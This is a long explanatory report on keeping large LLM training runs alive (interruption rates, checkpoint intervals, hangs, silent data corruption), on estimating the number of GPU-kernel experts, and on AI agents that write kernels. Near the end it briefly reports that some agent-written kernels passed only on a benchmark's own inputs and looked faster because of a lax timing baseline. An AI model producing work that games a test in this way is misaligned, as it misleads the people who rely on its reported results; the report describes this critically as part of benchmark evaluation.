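Meta published the best-known figures on interruptions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained its 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, and over one 54-day stretch the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for firmware upgrades and changes of configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every 3.1 hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. A single GPU is fairly reliable, with one unexpected interruption for every 5.8 years of GPU time, but 16,384 GPUs accumulate that much time in 3.1 hours.

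*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 run at eight GPUs per server. Hardware still caused 78% of interruptions, but different parts were failing. GPU memory accounted for 22.9%, and devices on the PCIe connections inside servers, which had caused almost no trouble before, accounted for 18%. Faulty computing circuits, previously the top cause, accounted for 7.4%, so an operator relying on the older figures would have checked the wrong parts first.

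New types of chip fail more often. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a cluster of recently introduced accelerators where jobs on more than 1,440 chips initially ran for a median of only 2.67 hours before something broke. Llama 3's training ran longer between failures on over ten times as many chips.

### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes work when the job fails. Suppose that a save stops training for C minutes, that operators save every T minutes, and that failures come every M minutes on average. Saving takes up about C/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 minutes of work every M minutes:

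lost share ≈ C/T + T/(2M)

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. That gives the checkpoint rule:

interval = √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)

At this interval, the share of time lost is √(2C/M). The table applies the rule to the Llama 3 failure rate and to the rate that Salpekar and colleagues estimate for 100,000 GPUs.

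| Mean time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Lost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (Llama 3) | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 3.1 hours (Llama 3) | 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4% |
| 18 minutes (100,000 GPUs) | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 33% |
| 18 minutes (100,000 GPUs) | 10 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 14% |

The rule is an approximation that works best when failures are much rarer than saves. It also leaves out the time needed to find the fault and restart. A ten-minute restart every 3.1 hours would take up another 5% of the time. Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time in Llama 3's training run was useful training, so each save probably paused the GPUs for well under a minute.

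ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, can save a model's state after every training step while slowing training by less than 0.9%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, ByteRobust, which copies the state into the memory of the same machine and of a second one while the GPUs are computing. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training. Once saving takes so little time, finding the fault becomes the slow part of recovery, as *SCOUT* (2026) points out, because the cluster stays idle until the operators know which machine to remove.

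Restarting also gets slower as clusters grow. On Meta's clusters, opening the network connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at the larger size took up to 10 minutes. If a restart takes 10 minutes and a failure comes every 18 minutes, the cluster trains for at most 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time.

Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the cluster into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the other 11 keep training. The returning replica copies the current weights from the others while they work on the next step, and it adds a gradient of zero to the sum for that step. Every replica applies the same sum, so all 12 end the step with identical weights.

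They calculate that this raises useful time from 44% to 80%. In their one test on 98,000 GPUs, the job stalled for about three minutes when they killed a replica and for another 100 seconds when it came back. The 80% figure assumes that two fixes, not yet tested at full scale, will halve the first stall. With the stalls they measured, useful time would be about 72%. The benefit also depends heavily on the failure rate. If servers failed as rarely as in the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 50 minutes, and 80% of the time would be left for training even with ordinary restarts.

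### Dead chips and hung collectives

A chip that fails completely usually produces an error message. ByteDance's operators typically learned of such failures within about a minute and located the faulty machine in 2 to 15 minutes. ByteRobust then removes the machine and brings in a standby that has already passed its checks and loaded its software. ByteDance sizes the pool of standbys from its machines' past failure rates, so that the pool should run short on only about one day in a hundred.

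A collective operation hangs when one GPU fails to join, or joins and stops, and the rest wait for it. By default, Nvidia's NCCL library times out only after 30 or 60 minutes. To find the faulty GPU sooner, a Meta tool collects records from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which ones are waiting for which others. It follows these chains to the GPU that is holding up the job. Meta's engineers tested the tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and put it on a short list in the rest.

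When a training run hangs, ByteRobust compares the functions that each machine's training program is running. Healthy machines mostly show the same list, so the system finds the odd ones and removes the whole group they belong to, without first working out the cause. In one hang it removed six machines and training resumed. Several days of testing then showed that two of the six had defective GPUs. The other four were healthy and went unused during the tests, a much smaller waste than leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a search.

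### Slow machines

A machine that slows down without failing holds up all the others. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, reports that such slowdowns wasted about 23,758 GPU-hours in a job on 4,096 GPUs, or 7% of its computing time. Every GPU's step takes longer, so engineers can't identify the slow machine by glancing at step times.

To find a slow GPU, Meta's engineers look for the one that spends the least time in collective operations, because it arrives last and barely has to wait for the others. Tencent's tool, ARGUS, goes further by recording the running time of every kernel on more than 10,000 GPUs, which slows training by less than 2%. It compares the same kernels across GPUs to narrow the search to a few GPUs. To avoid overloading the storage system, it first compresses each GPU's records for a step from about 10 MB to 2.7 KB.

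The cause of a slowdown can lie outside the GPU. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, because midday heat made the GPUs lower their clock speeds. At Microsoft, a language model helped engineers find two previously unknown causes. Data left in a machine's memory by an earlier job was slowing the next one, and Python's memory clean-up was pausing different machines at different times. Fixing both raised average throughput from 85% of its peak to 98%.

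### Silent data corruption

Some faulty chips return wrong numbers without raising an error. AllReduce sums gradients across chips, so a wrong gradient from one chip can corrupt the weights on all of them. Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that such errors could affect its training every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (2026).

Operators usually notice the effects of silent data corruption before its cause. ByteRobust raises an alarm if the loss or the overall size of the gradients jumps fivefold, or if a result becomes NaN ("not a number", the value a chip returns for an undefined calculation). By then, the wrong number is already in the weights. The size of the jump is also a poor guide to the damage. *TrainSDC* reports that some large errors fade as training continues, while others permanently bias later updates. One remedy is to redo the last step when an update looks suspicious.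 *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found that this worked well, though its largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

Finding a faulty chip is harder than detecting the numerical errors it causes. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 37 interruptions from numerical faults, and engineers traced them all to seven servers. The investigations took several hours to several days. In one, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server had held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Meta then built a test that runs the same training steps on many servers and checks that the results match exactly. To make the results repeatable, its engineers had to turn off FlashAttention's optimizations and force Nvidia's cuDNN library to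 use slower, deterministic methods.

Such a fault may not show up in a standard hardware test, so ByteRobust can also replay a shortened version of the real job on groups of machines. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first replay, each group has four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 goes wrong. In the second, the system groups machines by the remainder after dividing their numbers by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong. Only machine 13 is in both groups. The method needs just two replays, but it assumes that only one machine is faulty, which ByteDance says is the common case. Its engineers had earlier needed more than eight hours of stress tests to locate a fault of this kind.

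### Loss spikes

The loss can jump because of rounding, data, faulty chips, a bug in new code or a poorly chosen training recipe. Operators can go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip the batch of data, undo the latest code change or adjust the learning rate. Some spikes pass on their own. Meta saw few spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene to stop the model from diverging.

Microsoft's team had a harder time and recorded how long it took to explain three failures:

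| Cause | Time to diagnose | Training wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical bug in the attention kernel | 4 days | Under an hour |
| Unsuitable activation ratio and weight decay | 11 days | 0.4 days |
| Unsuitable starting weights | 14 days | 15 days |

The third was the most expensive because the damage built up unnoticed for tens of thousands of steps. The team then compared its failed model with several successful open ones. In the successful models, the average size of the weights in the expert networks generally grew from the first layers to the last, while in the failed model it dipped in the middle. By watching for this dip, the team caught a problem at step 6,000 of a later run, which they would have expected to collapse at around step 30,000. The team suggests that stable training may require the pattern seen in the successful models, but the evidence comes from only a handful of models.

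### What the public records contain

In 2022 Meta released the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B on 992 GPUs. It lists more than 40 interruptions in two weeks, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). That is an average of at least one every 8.4 hours, or about six times Llama 3's rate per GPU. A logbook like this is useful to newcomers because it records the wrong guesses and the order in which people tried things, which a table of causes leaves out.

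Few groups publish records of their training runs, as the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) remarks. Its own team had to queue a new job by hand after every error. *LLM360 K2* (2025), on an open 65-billion-parameter model, reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs. The team kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use and swapped them in when problems arose. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, published playbooks in 2025 that explain how to divide training among many GPUs and how its own team prepared and ran a project. These records teach the routine work well, but a team with a few hundred GPUs sees as many failures in a year as a team with 16,000 sees in a few weeks.

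For larger clusters, most public knowledge comes from company papers. ByteDance's MegaScale paper of 2024 described training on 12,288 GPUs, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites more than 100 recoveries during a run of several weeks. Wan and colleagues add that MegaScale could spot a hang early from a drop in network traffic, but people still had to find the cause. Papers like these give totals, designs and a few chosen cases, but rarely include the daily log, the alarm thresholds operators settled on, or the suspected causes they ruled out. Google has said even less about Gemini. Salpekar and colleagues quote its statement that training now continues automatically on fewer chips after a local failure, and note that it gave no further details.

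Companies can lose this knowledge too. *No Second Run* (2026), an account of training a 30-billion-parameter model, says the typical waste in a long run is reinvestigating a question that someone settled weeks earlier. The team kept a shared record of metrics, code changes and failed explanations, and had AI agents search it.

### Who is still on call

Ordinary automation already handled most restarts before AI agents arrived. Only three of the 419 unexpected interruptions during Llama 3's training needed significant manual work. Across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, removing a machine that had failed a live check fixed 33% of failures, retrying fixed 23%, and reverting recent code changes fixed 9%. About 1% of failures required the two-replay search.

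In March 2025, the software on Microsoft's cluster recovered from 43% of hardware failures without human help, and by July it recovered from 98%. The average recovery time fell from 2.5 hours to under 10 minutes. Most of that drop came in April, when the team introduced automatic rules for known faults, so AI explains only part of the improvement. Language-model agents handle faults that the rules don't cover. One agent suggests a cause, another writes code that compares each machine with its neighbors and with its own past behavior, and a third evaluates the result. Other agents turn the finding into a new rule and test it on old data before adding it. The team warns that the agents' accuracy is unpredictable and that an untested rule could destabilize the cluster.

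Agents are also starting to explain faults in the training itself. In the *No Second Run* project, they noticed that two layers were sending far too many tokens to some experts, although the average over all layers looked normal. The project credits its agents with five diagnoses in about a month, each of which cut across the data, the recipe or the training software. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) found that researchers had tested AI diagnosis on real incidents in AI clusters, but not whether AI can then repair the fault.

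Automatic recovery's high success rates are based on the number of failures, and the failures it can't fix take far more time each. Numerical faults caused 5.5% of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, but a single one could occupy engineers for days. Engineers also stop many runs deliberately to change code or data, which accounted for 17% of all incidents on ByteDance's platform over three months. So the person on call now spends less time swapping machines and more on problems that automation has failed to solve.

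That work depends on experience with real systems. In *Agentic Monitoring*, Congdon (2026) argues that operators have less first-hand knowledge of the code they run as AI writes more of it. Congdon is a software engineer writing about software operations in general, and offers no measurements. Congdon welcomes the change, and quotes Anthropic on the Claude agents that watch individual parts of its source-control system and catch subtle problems that ordinary alarms miss.

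## How many experts there are, where they work and what they maintain

Nobody has counted the people who can find out why a collective operation hangs or an attention kernel gives wrong results. National labor statistics group them with software developers in general. A figure of a few thousand circulates. For example, Silicon Wire's *Standard Kernel Raises $20M* (2026), which AI agents researched and wrote, gives "perhaps a few thousand qualified individuals globally" without a source or method.

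Any estimate depends on who counts as an expert. Many more people can write a usable Triton kernel than can find a compiler fault in SASS. The estimate below covers everyone whose job is to write or repair kernels, compilers, communication libraries or low-precision training code, which is a larger group than the people who could do this work without AI.

### A rough count

Publications give a minimum count of these experts. FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 have six authors each, DeepSeek's three kernel and communication libraries have 13 in total, and TileLang has 11. Nvidia's 2025 paper on 4-bit training credits 38 people with work on numerics and evaluations. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), on Meta's training with AMD GPUs, has 58 authors. These lists add up to 132 names, with Tri Dao on two of them. Some of the 58 may have managed the project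 or worked on hardware. The true total must be far higher, because most companies never publish the names of their kernel writers.

Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* (2026) quotes Ian Buck, who led the creation of CUDA, as saying that the organization that designs Nvidia's chips has "thousands of software and kernel engineers". He also said that 400 Nvidia engineers had spent four months speeding up a single model, DeepSeek-R1, on Blackwell systems. That is about 133 person-years of work. They made 38 major optimizations and quadrupled the speed. CUDA began with far fewer people. Stephen Jones, a CUDA architect who joined after version 1.0, told Computerworld that he was "in the first dozen".

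The table adds up employers. The second column contains public facts, and the last two contain assumptions based on them.

| Employers | Public fact | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 400 engineers on one model, "thousands" in all | 400 | 3,000 |
| AMD | Dozens of engineers handling one firm's bug reports | 50 | 1,000 |
| Ten other large companies, at 50 to 300 people each | 58 authors of Meta's paper | 500 | 3,000 |
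| Start-ups, universities and independent programmers | 487 contributors to one PyTorch release | 100 | 500 |
| Total | | 1,050 | 7,500 |

The low figure for Nvidia counts only the DeepSeek-R1 team, and the high figure is based on reading "thousands" as 3,000. The high figure for AMD is a third of Nvidia's. Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, the firm in the AMD row, reported the most bugs in AMD's software for many months. The last row counts either a fifth of PyTorch's contributors or all of them.

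Each of these steps can be disputed. Buck's thousands include people who write drivers, profilers and scientific libraries. Ten may be too few large companies, since Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek already make ten. A few thousand falls inside the range, but so would most guesses, because the top of the range is seven times the bottom.

Job postings give a second estimate. In 2026 the Inference Jobs board listed 377 openings under *GPU Performance Engineering Jobs* and 41 under *GPU Software Engineering Jobs*. If between one in ten and one in twenty jobs are vacant, the first list implies about 3,800 to 7,500 jobs and the second about 410 to 820. The estimate therefore depends more on the choice of list than on the vacancy rate. The longer list also includes jobs in technical support and signal processing, and the board omits employers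 that advertise only elsewhere.

### What employers pay

Advertisements are better evidence of pay than of numbers, because the employer states the range. These are annual base salaries from 2026, without bonuses or shares:

| Employer | Job | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Senior software engineer, matrix multiplication | $184,000–287,500 |
| Nvidia | GPU performance engineer, neural reconstruction | $224,000–431,300 |
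| Baseten | GPU kernel engineer | $180,000–360,000 |
| Vast.ai | Systems and GPU research engineer | $160,000–320,000 |
| Together AI | Systems research engineer, GPU programming | $160,000–230,000 |
| Vultr | Senior GPU engineer | $190,000–210,000 |

The first job, Nvidia's *Senior Software Engineer, Matrix Multiplication* (2026), posted on 12 August, is the closest to the work in question. Nvidia wants a master's degree or equivalent experience, preferably six or more years of work on machine-learning systems, and hands-on experience with matrix multiplication. It accepts kernel experience in CUDA C++, cuTile, Triton "or similar". For this post at least, it doesn't require applicants to have placed their own waits or laid out their own shared memory.

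A "GPU engineer" may not write kernels. Vultr's *Senior GPU Engineer* (2026) is an October advertisement for someone to test and run GPU clusters, and its listed requirements include Linux and Python but not CUDA. Expert kernel engineers are also wanted for a newer task. Makora's *GPU Kernel Engineer* (2026) is a start-up's March advertisement for such experts to help train AI agents to write kernels as they do. It is still unclear how these agents will affect hiring.

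Summaries of many advertisements are less reliable than they look. Inference Jobs based its pay figures on 13 of the 377 openings in one list and 11 of the 41 in the other. For both lists it reports that the middle half of salaries runs from $152,000 to $356,500, but it also gives a narrower "overall range", which is impossible if the two ranges describe the same salaries. It may have calculated the overall range by averaging the low ends and the high ends of the advertised ranges.

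Older pay figures come from US job postings that Buntz (2024) collected on 25 November 2024 for *Amazon, Apple and NVIDIA compete for GPU talent*. Employers offered senior performance engineers $180,000 to $340,000 and specialists in profiling machine-learning code $270,000 to $420,000. Pay for GPU compiler engineers averaged $202,200. Buntz warned that the data did not cover the whole market. Some of the jobs are in chip design. The article describes the sample as more than 500 postings in one place and more than 500 organizations in another.

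The top base salary for Nvidia's senior GPU system software engineers was $339,250 in Buntz's data. In 2026 Nvidia advertised up to $356,500, about 5% more, for a senior systems software engineer working on its CUDA profiler. If a shortage has become much worse since 2024, it has barely raised this salary band. But Nvidia also pays in shares, so total pay may have risen much faster. Because the advertised figures exclude shares, they can't be used to check Silicon Wire's figure of more than $400,000 in total pay for senior GPU programmers.

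### Employers and countries

Nvidia dominates the openings as well as the headcount. It posted eight of the 12 jobs that showed pay on the longer Inference Jobs list. Its engineers also work on other companies' code. Buck said they keep improving kernels with customers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft after a chip ships. An AI laboratory may therefore run kernels that Nvidia's engineers know better than the laboratory's own staff do.

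Independent compiler companies have been moving closer to chip makers. Modular, founded by Chris Lattner and Tim Davis, who met at Google, developed Mojo, a language for writing kernels on several makers' chips. Modular says all the kernels in its serving software are written in Mojo. The company had more than 130 staff in late 2025, and the chip designer Qualcomm bought it in July 2026, according to Modular's website. In late 2025, Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a chip company with its own compiler.

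Where these experts work is harder to establish, because Buntz's data covers only the United States. Santa Clara, California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, had the most top-paying jobs in that data. Nvidia also advertises jobs in Toronto and Tel Aviv. China probably has a large share of the experts, because DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent each published major work described in earlier sections.

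Shan and colleagues report that most of the best engineers at AMD, an American company, are in Shanghai, and that engineers in China build many of the most important parts of ROCm, AMD's programming platform. They mention the teams responsible for a communication library, for moving cached data off the GPU, and for helping customers split model serving across machines. Some of the engineers they praise work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., seven days a week.

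This is a customer's judgment, and nobody has published a headcount to check it against. Shan and colleagues file more bug reports on AMD's software than anyone else, so they know the people who respond quickly, many of whom work on model serving. They would be less likely to notice engineers who design compilers or maintain libraries for scientific computing. But if they are even roughly right, AMD would lose many of the people who repair its AI software under a rule that restricted its work in China.

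### How to calculate a truck factor

A large workforce can still depend on a handful of people for one piece of code. A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would cripple it. The concern predates the measure. In 1994 a Python user asked the language's mailing list what would happen if its creator, Guido van Rossum, disappeared, having just come from a meeting where this risk was the main objection to adopting Python.

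That story opens the argument of Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, who calculate the number from a project's commit history, the record of who changed which file and when. For each file, every developer gets a score:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. D is the number of changes the developer made, and A is the number everyone else made. A developer is an author of the file if the score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

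Suppose Ana created a kernel file and changed it 10 times, Ben changed it 20 times, and Cy changed it once. Ben scores 5.78, Ana 5.04 and Cy 2.35. Ana's score is 87% of Ben's, so both count as authors, but Cy does not.

The program then removes the author with the most files and checks how many files still have an author. It repeats this until fewer than half of the files have one, and the number of people removed is the truck factor. Suppose a project has ten files, with Ana as an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 5 to 8, and Cy of files 9 and 10. Removing Ana leaves six files with an author, and removing Ben as well leaves only two, so the truck factor is 2.

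Avelino and colleagues applied this to 133 popular GitHub projects and found a truck factor of 1 or 2 in 65% of them. They then asked developers of 67 projects whether the results were right. Of those who gave valid answers, 84% agreed at least partly that the program had found the main authors, but only 53% were at least partly positive about the truck factor.

The truck factor can also depend heavily on which files the program includes. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the program included the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers had written, and 2 when it left them out. The formula gives every change equal weight, whether the developer rewrote a kernel's inner loop or corrected a comment.

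Projects sometimes recover after losing every developer in their truck factor. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) found that 315 of 1,932 popular GitHub projects had suffered this loss, and that new developers had taken over 128 of the 315.

### PyTorch, vLLM and the kernel libraries

*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public analysis of contributors to a major AI framework. It examines PyTorch's history up to September 2022, when Meta handed the project to the Linux Foundation. By then 738 developers had made at least five commits each, and 61% of them worked at Meta. Half of all commits came from 43 people. This shows a dependence on a few people similar to what a truck factor measures, although it is based on commits instead of on which files still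 have an author.

The 43 are about 6% of the 738. If the same share applied to the wider field, 6% of the 1,050 to 7,500 people estimated above would be roughly 60 to 440. This range is a guess based on another guess, because someone who makes many commits isn't necessarily a deep expert, and much of PyTorch has nothing to do with kernels.

Meta's handover of PyTorch is also the best-documented case of a main employer giving up control. Companies including AMD, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft now sit with Meta on PyTorch's governing board. Osborne and colleagues cite research that found no significant net increase in contributions after the change. Meta contributed less, while makers of AI chips, which want PyTorch to run well on their own hardware, contributed more.

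PyTorch is busier in 2026. According to the release announcements, 432 people contributed to PyTorch 2.11 in March, 526 to 2.13 in July and 487 to 2.14 in September. Contributors averaged about six commits each in every release. These averages don't show whether a few dozen people still do half the work.

vLLM, the most widely used open program for serving language models, has a much larger crowd of occasional contributors. In a slide deck called *Project Update*, Smith counted more than 2,000 contributors from over 50 major companies. According to the release notes for vLLM *v0.29.0*, from September 2026, 277 people made the 594 commits in that version, and 91 of them were contributing for the first time. That is about two commits each.

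Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, reports that developers merged 1,918 commits in June 2026, or 64 a day, all of which someone had to review. vLLM supports more than 1,000 model architectures, and contributors can add one without understanding the scheduler or the attention kernels. As with Homebrew's recipes, only a small core of contributors may therefore understand those parts. Smith, one of the core maintainers, works at Red Hat. Luu works at Inferact, whose staff help run vLLM's testing and releases.

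FlashAttention's core contributor is easier to identify, because Dao is the only person named on all four papers. Dao's departure would matter less now than in 2023, since other people worked on the last two versions and cuDNN offers a substitute.

For OpenAI's Triton and Nvidia's NCCL, the company in control may matter as much as the number of contributors. Osborne and colleagues point out that a company that hosts an open project can decide its direction alone, or even change its license. Other developers can copy the code and continue separately, but they then need their own experts. AMD faced a version of this problem when Nvidia declined to help it adapt to the NCCL rewrite.

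### What commit counts miss

A low truck factor can make a project look more fragile than it is, because people also learn code without committing to it. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade and Tüzün, 2022; "bus factor" is another name for the truck factor) surveyed 269 engineers about how knowledge spreads in their teams. Knowledge spread partly through code review and meetings, neither of which leaves an authored commit. The paper's algorithm includes both, and it predicted truck factors and key developers slightly better than Avelino and colleagues' method. The small improvement suggests that commit counts alone give a fairly good estimate, at least in the teams tested.

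Commit histories omit more experts in company projects. Osborne and colleagues describe how a company often has one or a few developers submit its code to an open project. The commit history then lists only those developers, though a whole team knows the code. The same happens when a company develops a library privately and publishes it in batches. Many companies also keep private forks, which are modified copies of public code. An engineer who has spent years on one may be able to repair the public version without appearing in its history.

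Even the employers of visible contributors are hard to identify. Email addresses revealed the affiliation of only 37% of PyTorch's contributors, so Osborne and colleagues had to label many by hand, which took three people a working week. Calculating a truck factor is much quicker. *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024) presents a free tool that calculates it for GitHub projects, shows which parts are most at risk and simulates departures. Researchers could avoid the Homebrew problem by running the tool only on the kernel directories of PyTorch or vLLM.

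AI agents introduce an error in the other direction. Avelino and colleagues treat authorship as a sign that someone can maintain a file. That was reasonable in 2016, when the person named on a commit had usually written the code. Stapleton built CUDA++ by directing AI agents, so a truck factor calculated from its commits would not show how much of it anyone could repair by hand.

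## What AI agents can now write

Stapleton's agents wrote code, ran it on the chip and corrected it until the output was right. Other agents write kernels in the same way. The method suits kernels because a program can time each attempt and compare its output with that of trusted code, so an agent can try many designs without human review.

### Writing, timing and revising

*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes a typical task on an AMD GPU. The agent receives a correct but slow Triton kernel for RMS norm, an operation that rescales each token's numbers to a standard size. The kernel makes two passes, one to add up the squares and one to divide. The agent also gets a guide to the chip and a script that compiles the kernel, checks its output on five input sizes and times 100 runs.

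The agent edits the kernel, compiles it, runs the tests, and profiles it to see where the time goes. Then it revises the kernel, perhaps by merging two passes or loading larger blocks of data at once. It may produce three versions within an hour. A separate program measures the final kernel, so the agent does not grade its own work.

An agent that keeps editing its latest version can get stuck on a poor design. *STARK* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead stores every attempt in a tree, with its running time and error messages. It usually builds on the fastest attempt, but 30 to 40% of the time it picks one at random, in case a slower design has more room to improve. The system divides the work among three agents, which plan changes, write code and repair failures, because a single general-purpose agent handled all of these roles inefficiently. Models also often chose the right optimization,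 such as tiling, but failed to turn it into valid CUDA, so the planning agent marks exactly where in the code each change belongs.

### From KernelBench to CUDA Agent

Stanford's *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the standard early test. It has 250 pieces of PyTorch code: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole networks. For each one, the model has to write a kernel that gives the same output faster. The best models of the time matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases.

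Dai, Wu and colleagues from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a model specifically to write GPU kernels (*CUDA Agent*, 2026). Expert kernels are too scarce and expensive to serve as training examples, so they used reinforcement learning, which scores each of a model's attempts and adjusts the model towards those that score well. Another language model wrote practice problems by chaining up to five PyTorch operations. The team kept 6,000 problems after dropping any that gave random or constant results, ran for less than 1 or more than 100 milliseconds, or closely resembled a KernelBench task.

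In each session the agent had up to 200 turns to profile the PyTorch version, write CUDA, test it and try again. A wrong kernel scored −1 and a correct one scored at least 1. The score rose to 2 if the kernel was more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beat `torch.compile` by more than 5%. Dai and colleagues didn't use the speedup itself as the score because operations that are much easier to speed up would have dominated the training.

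The first training run collapsed after 17 steps. CUDA code made up less than 0.01% of the model's original training data, so the model gave many CUDA tokens probabilities of around one in a billion. The training algorithm divides a token's new probability by its old one. At such small values, the rounding difference between two 16-bit formats made the ratio swing wildly, much as a precision mismatch stalled the small model that Dirhoussi and colleagues tested. The team fixed this by training first on single attempts and then on the agent's own successful sessions. After that, training stayed stable for at least 150 steps.

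These are the results on KernelBench. The average speed is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large gains.

| Model | Correct kernels | Faster than `torch.compile` | Average speed relative to `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6, before this training | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69× |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 69.6% | 1.42× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.46× |
| CUDA Agent | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11× |

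On the 50 whole networks, CUDA Agent beat `torch.compile` in 90% of cases according to the detailed results, and in 92% according to the abstract.

Scores like these depend on how fast the PyTorch code runs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *KernelBench-Verified* that KernelBench's standard timing leaves TF32 off. TF32 sends 32-bit matrix multiplications to the tensor cores at slightly reduced precision. With it off, a generated kernel that only calls cuBLAS can look like a big improvement on PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for PyTorch and added stricter tests, which caught some kernels that worked only on the benchmark's own inputs. The average speed of kernels from GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's.

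Each model in that comparison had five independent tries and no feedback, so the figures don't measure what an agent can achieve by profiling and revising. The researchers also measured memory use, which speed scores leave out, and found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more GPU memory than PyTorch did.

### Scores against the hardware limit

Researchers can avoid choosing a software baseline by comparing a kernel with the chip's theoretical limit, which Nvidia calls "speed of light", or SOL. Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench does this for 235 problems from open models. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor worked with Nvidia on all 235. One agent assigned work to the others, which ran for three weeks and tested their kernels on 27 B200 GPUs. In separate runs, they wrote kernels in CUDA with hand-written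 PTX and in CuTe DSL, which barely appears in public training data.

The agents beat the baseline on 149 problems and more than doubled its speed on 45. Their average gain was 38%, over PyTorch code that a single agent had already optimized. The benchmark also scores each kernel by how near it comes to the limit:

score = (baseline time − limit) / [(kernel time − limit) + (baseline time − limit)]

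A kernel as slow as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Cursor's median score was 0.56. If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds and the limit is 1, a kernel with that score takes about 1.79, closing only about a fifth of the gap. The agents' best-known kernel, for a form of attention, scored 0.97 and was 84% faster than a human-optimized kernel from FlashInfer, a public library. Their matrix multiplication reached 86% of cuBLAS's speed, while one programmer reached 95% by hand on an older task. On some small shapes, the agents' version was up to 9% faster than cuBLAS.

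Scores on this benchmark rose quickly. *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026), from the company doubleAI, reports that the company's system beat the baselines on 90% of the same problems after one day of search. Its kernels were 2.24 times as fast as the baselines on average.

An independent leaderboard, also called KernelBench, compares new coding agents as they come out. It scores their kernels against each GPU's roofline and publishes the full record of every agent's work, according to Manifund's *KernelBench*, a post by the person who runs the leaderboard. One of its tracks is for megakernels, which fuse a long series of operations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the first genuine megakernel to run as a single launch, and it was 18.7 times as fast as the reference code. That speedup doesn't show how close the kernel came to the roofline.

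### Tests on production code

Agents gain much less when their kernels have to work inside real systems. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' kernels with those already shipped in production software, using 384 tasks drawn from 47 model architectures. It tests five agents on a subset of 11 models, using 6,900 agent-hours. Two of the agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are general coding agents. KDA and AKO, both from a kernel-writing contest, add planning, profiling and review around agents of that kind. The fifth, Dr. Kernel, is a model trained to write Triton.

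The researchers timed the winning kernels in isolation and then put them into the complete models. When a model crashed or gave badly wrong output, they removed kernels until it ran.

| Agent | Speedup of whole layers, timed alone | Speedup of complete models | Models that ran correctly, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 6.48× | 1.15× | 7 |
| Claude Code | 4.74× | 1.09× | 6 |
| KDA | 3.05× | 1.13× | 11 |
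| Codex | 2.92× | 0.96× | 5 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.97× | 0.98× | 9 |

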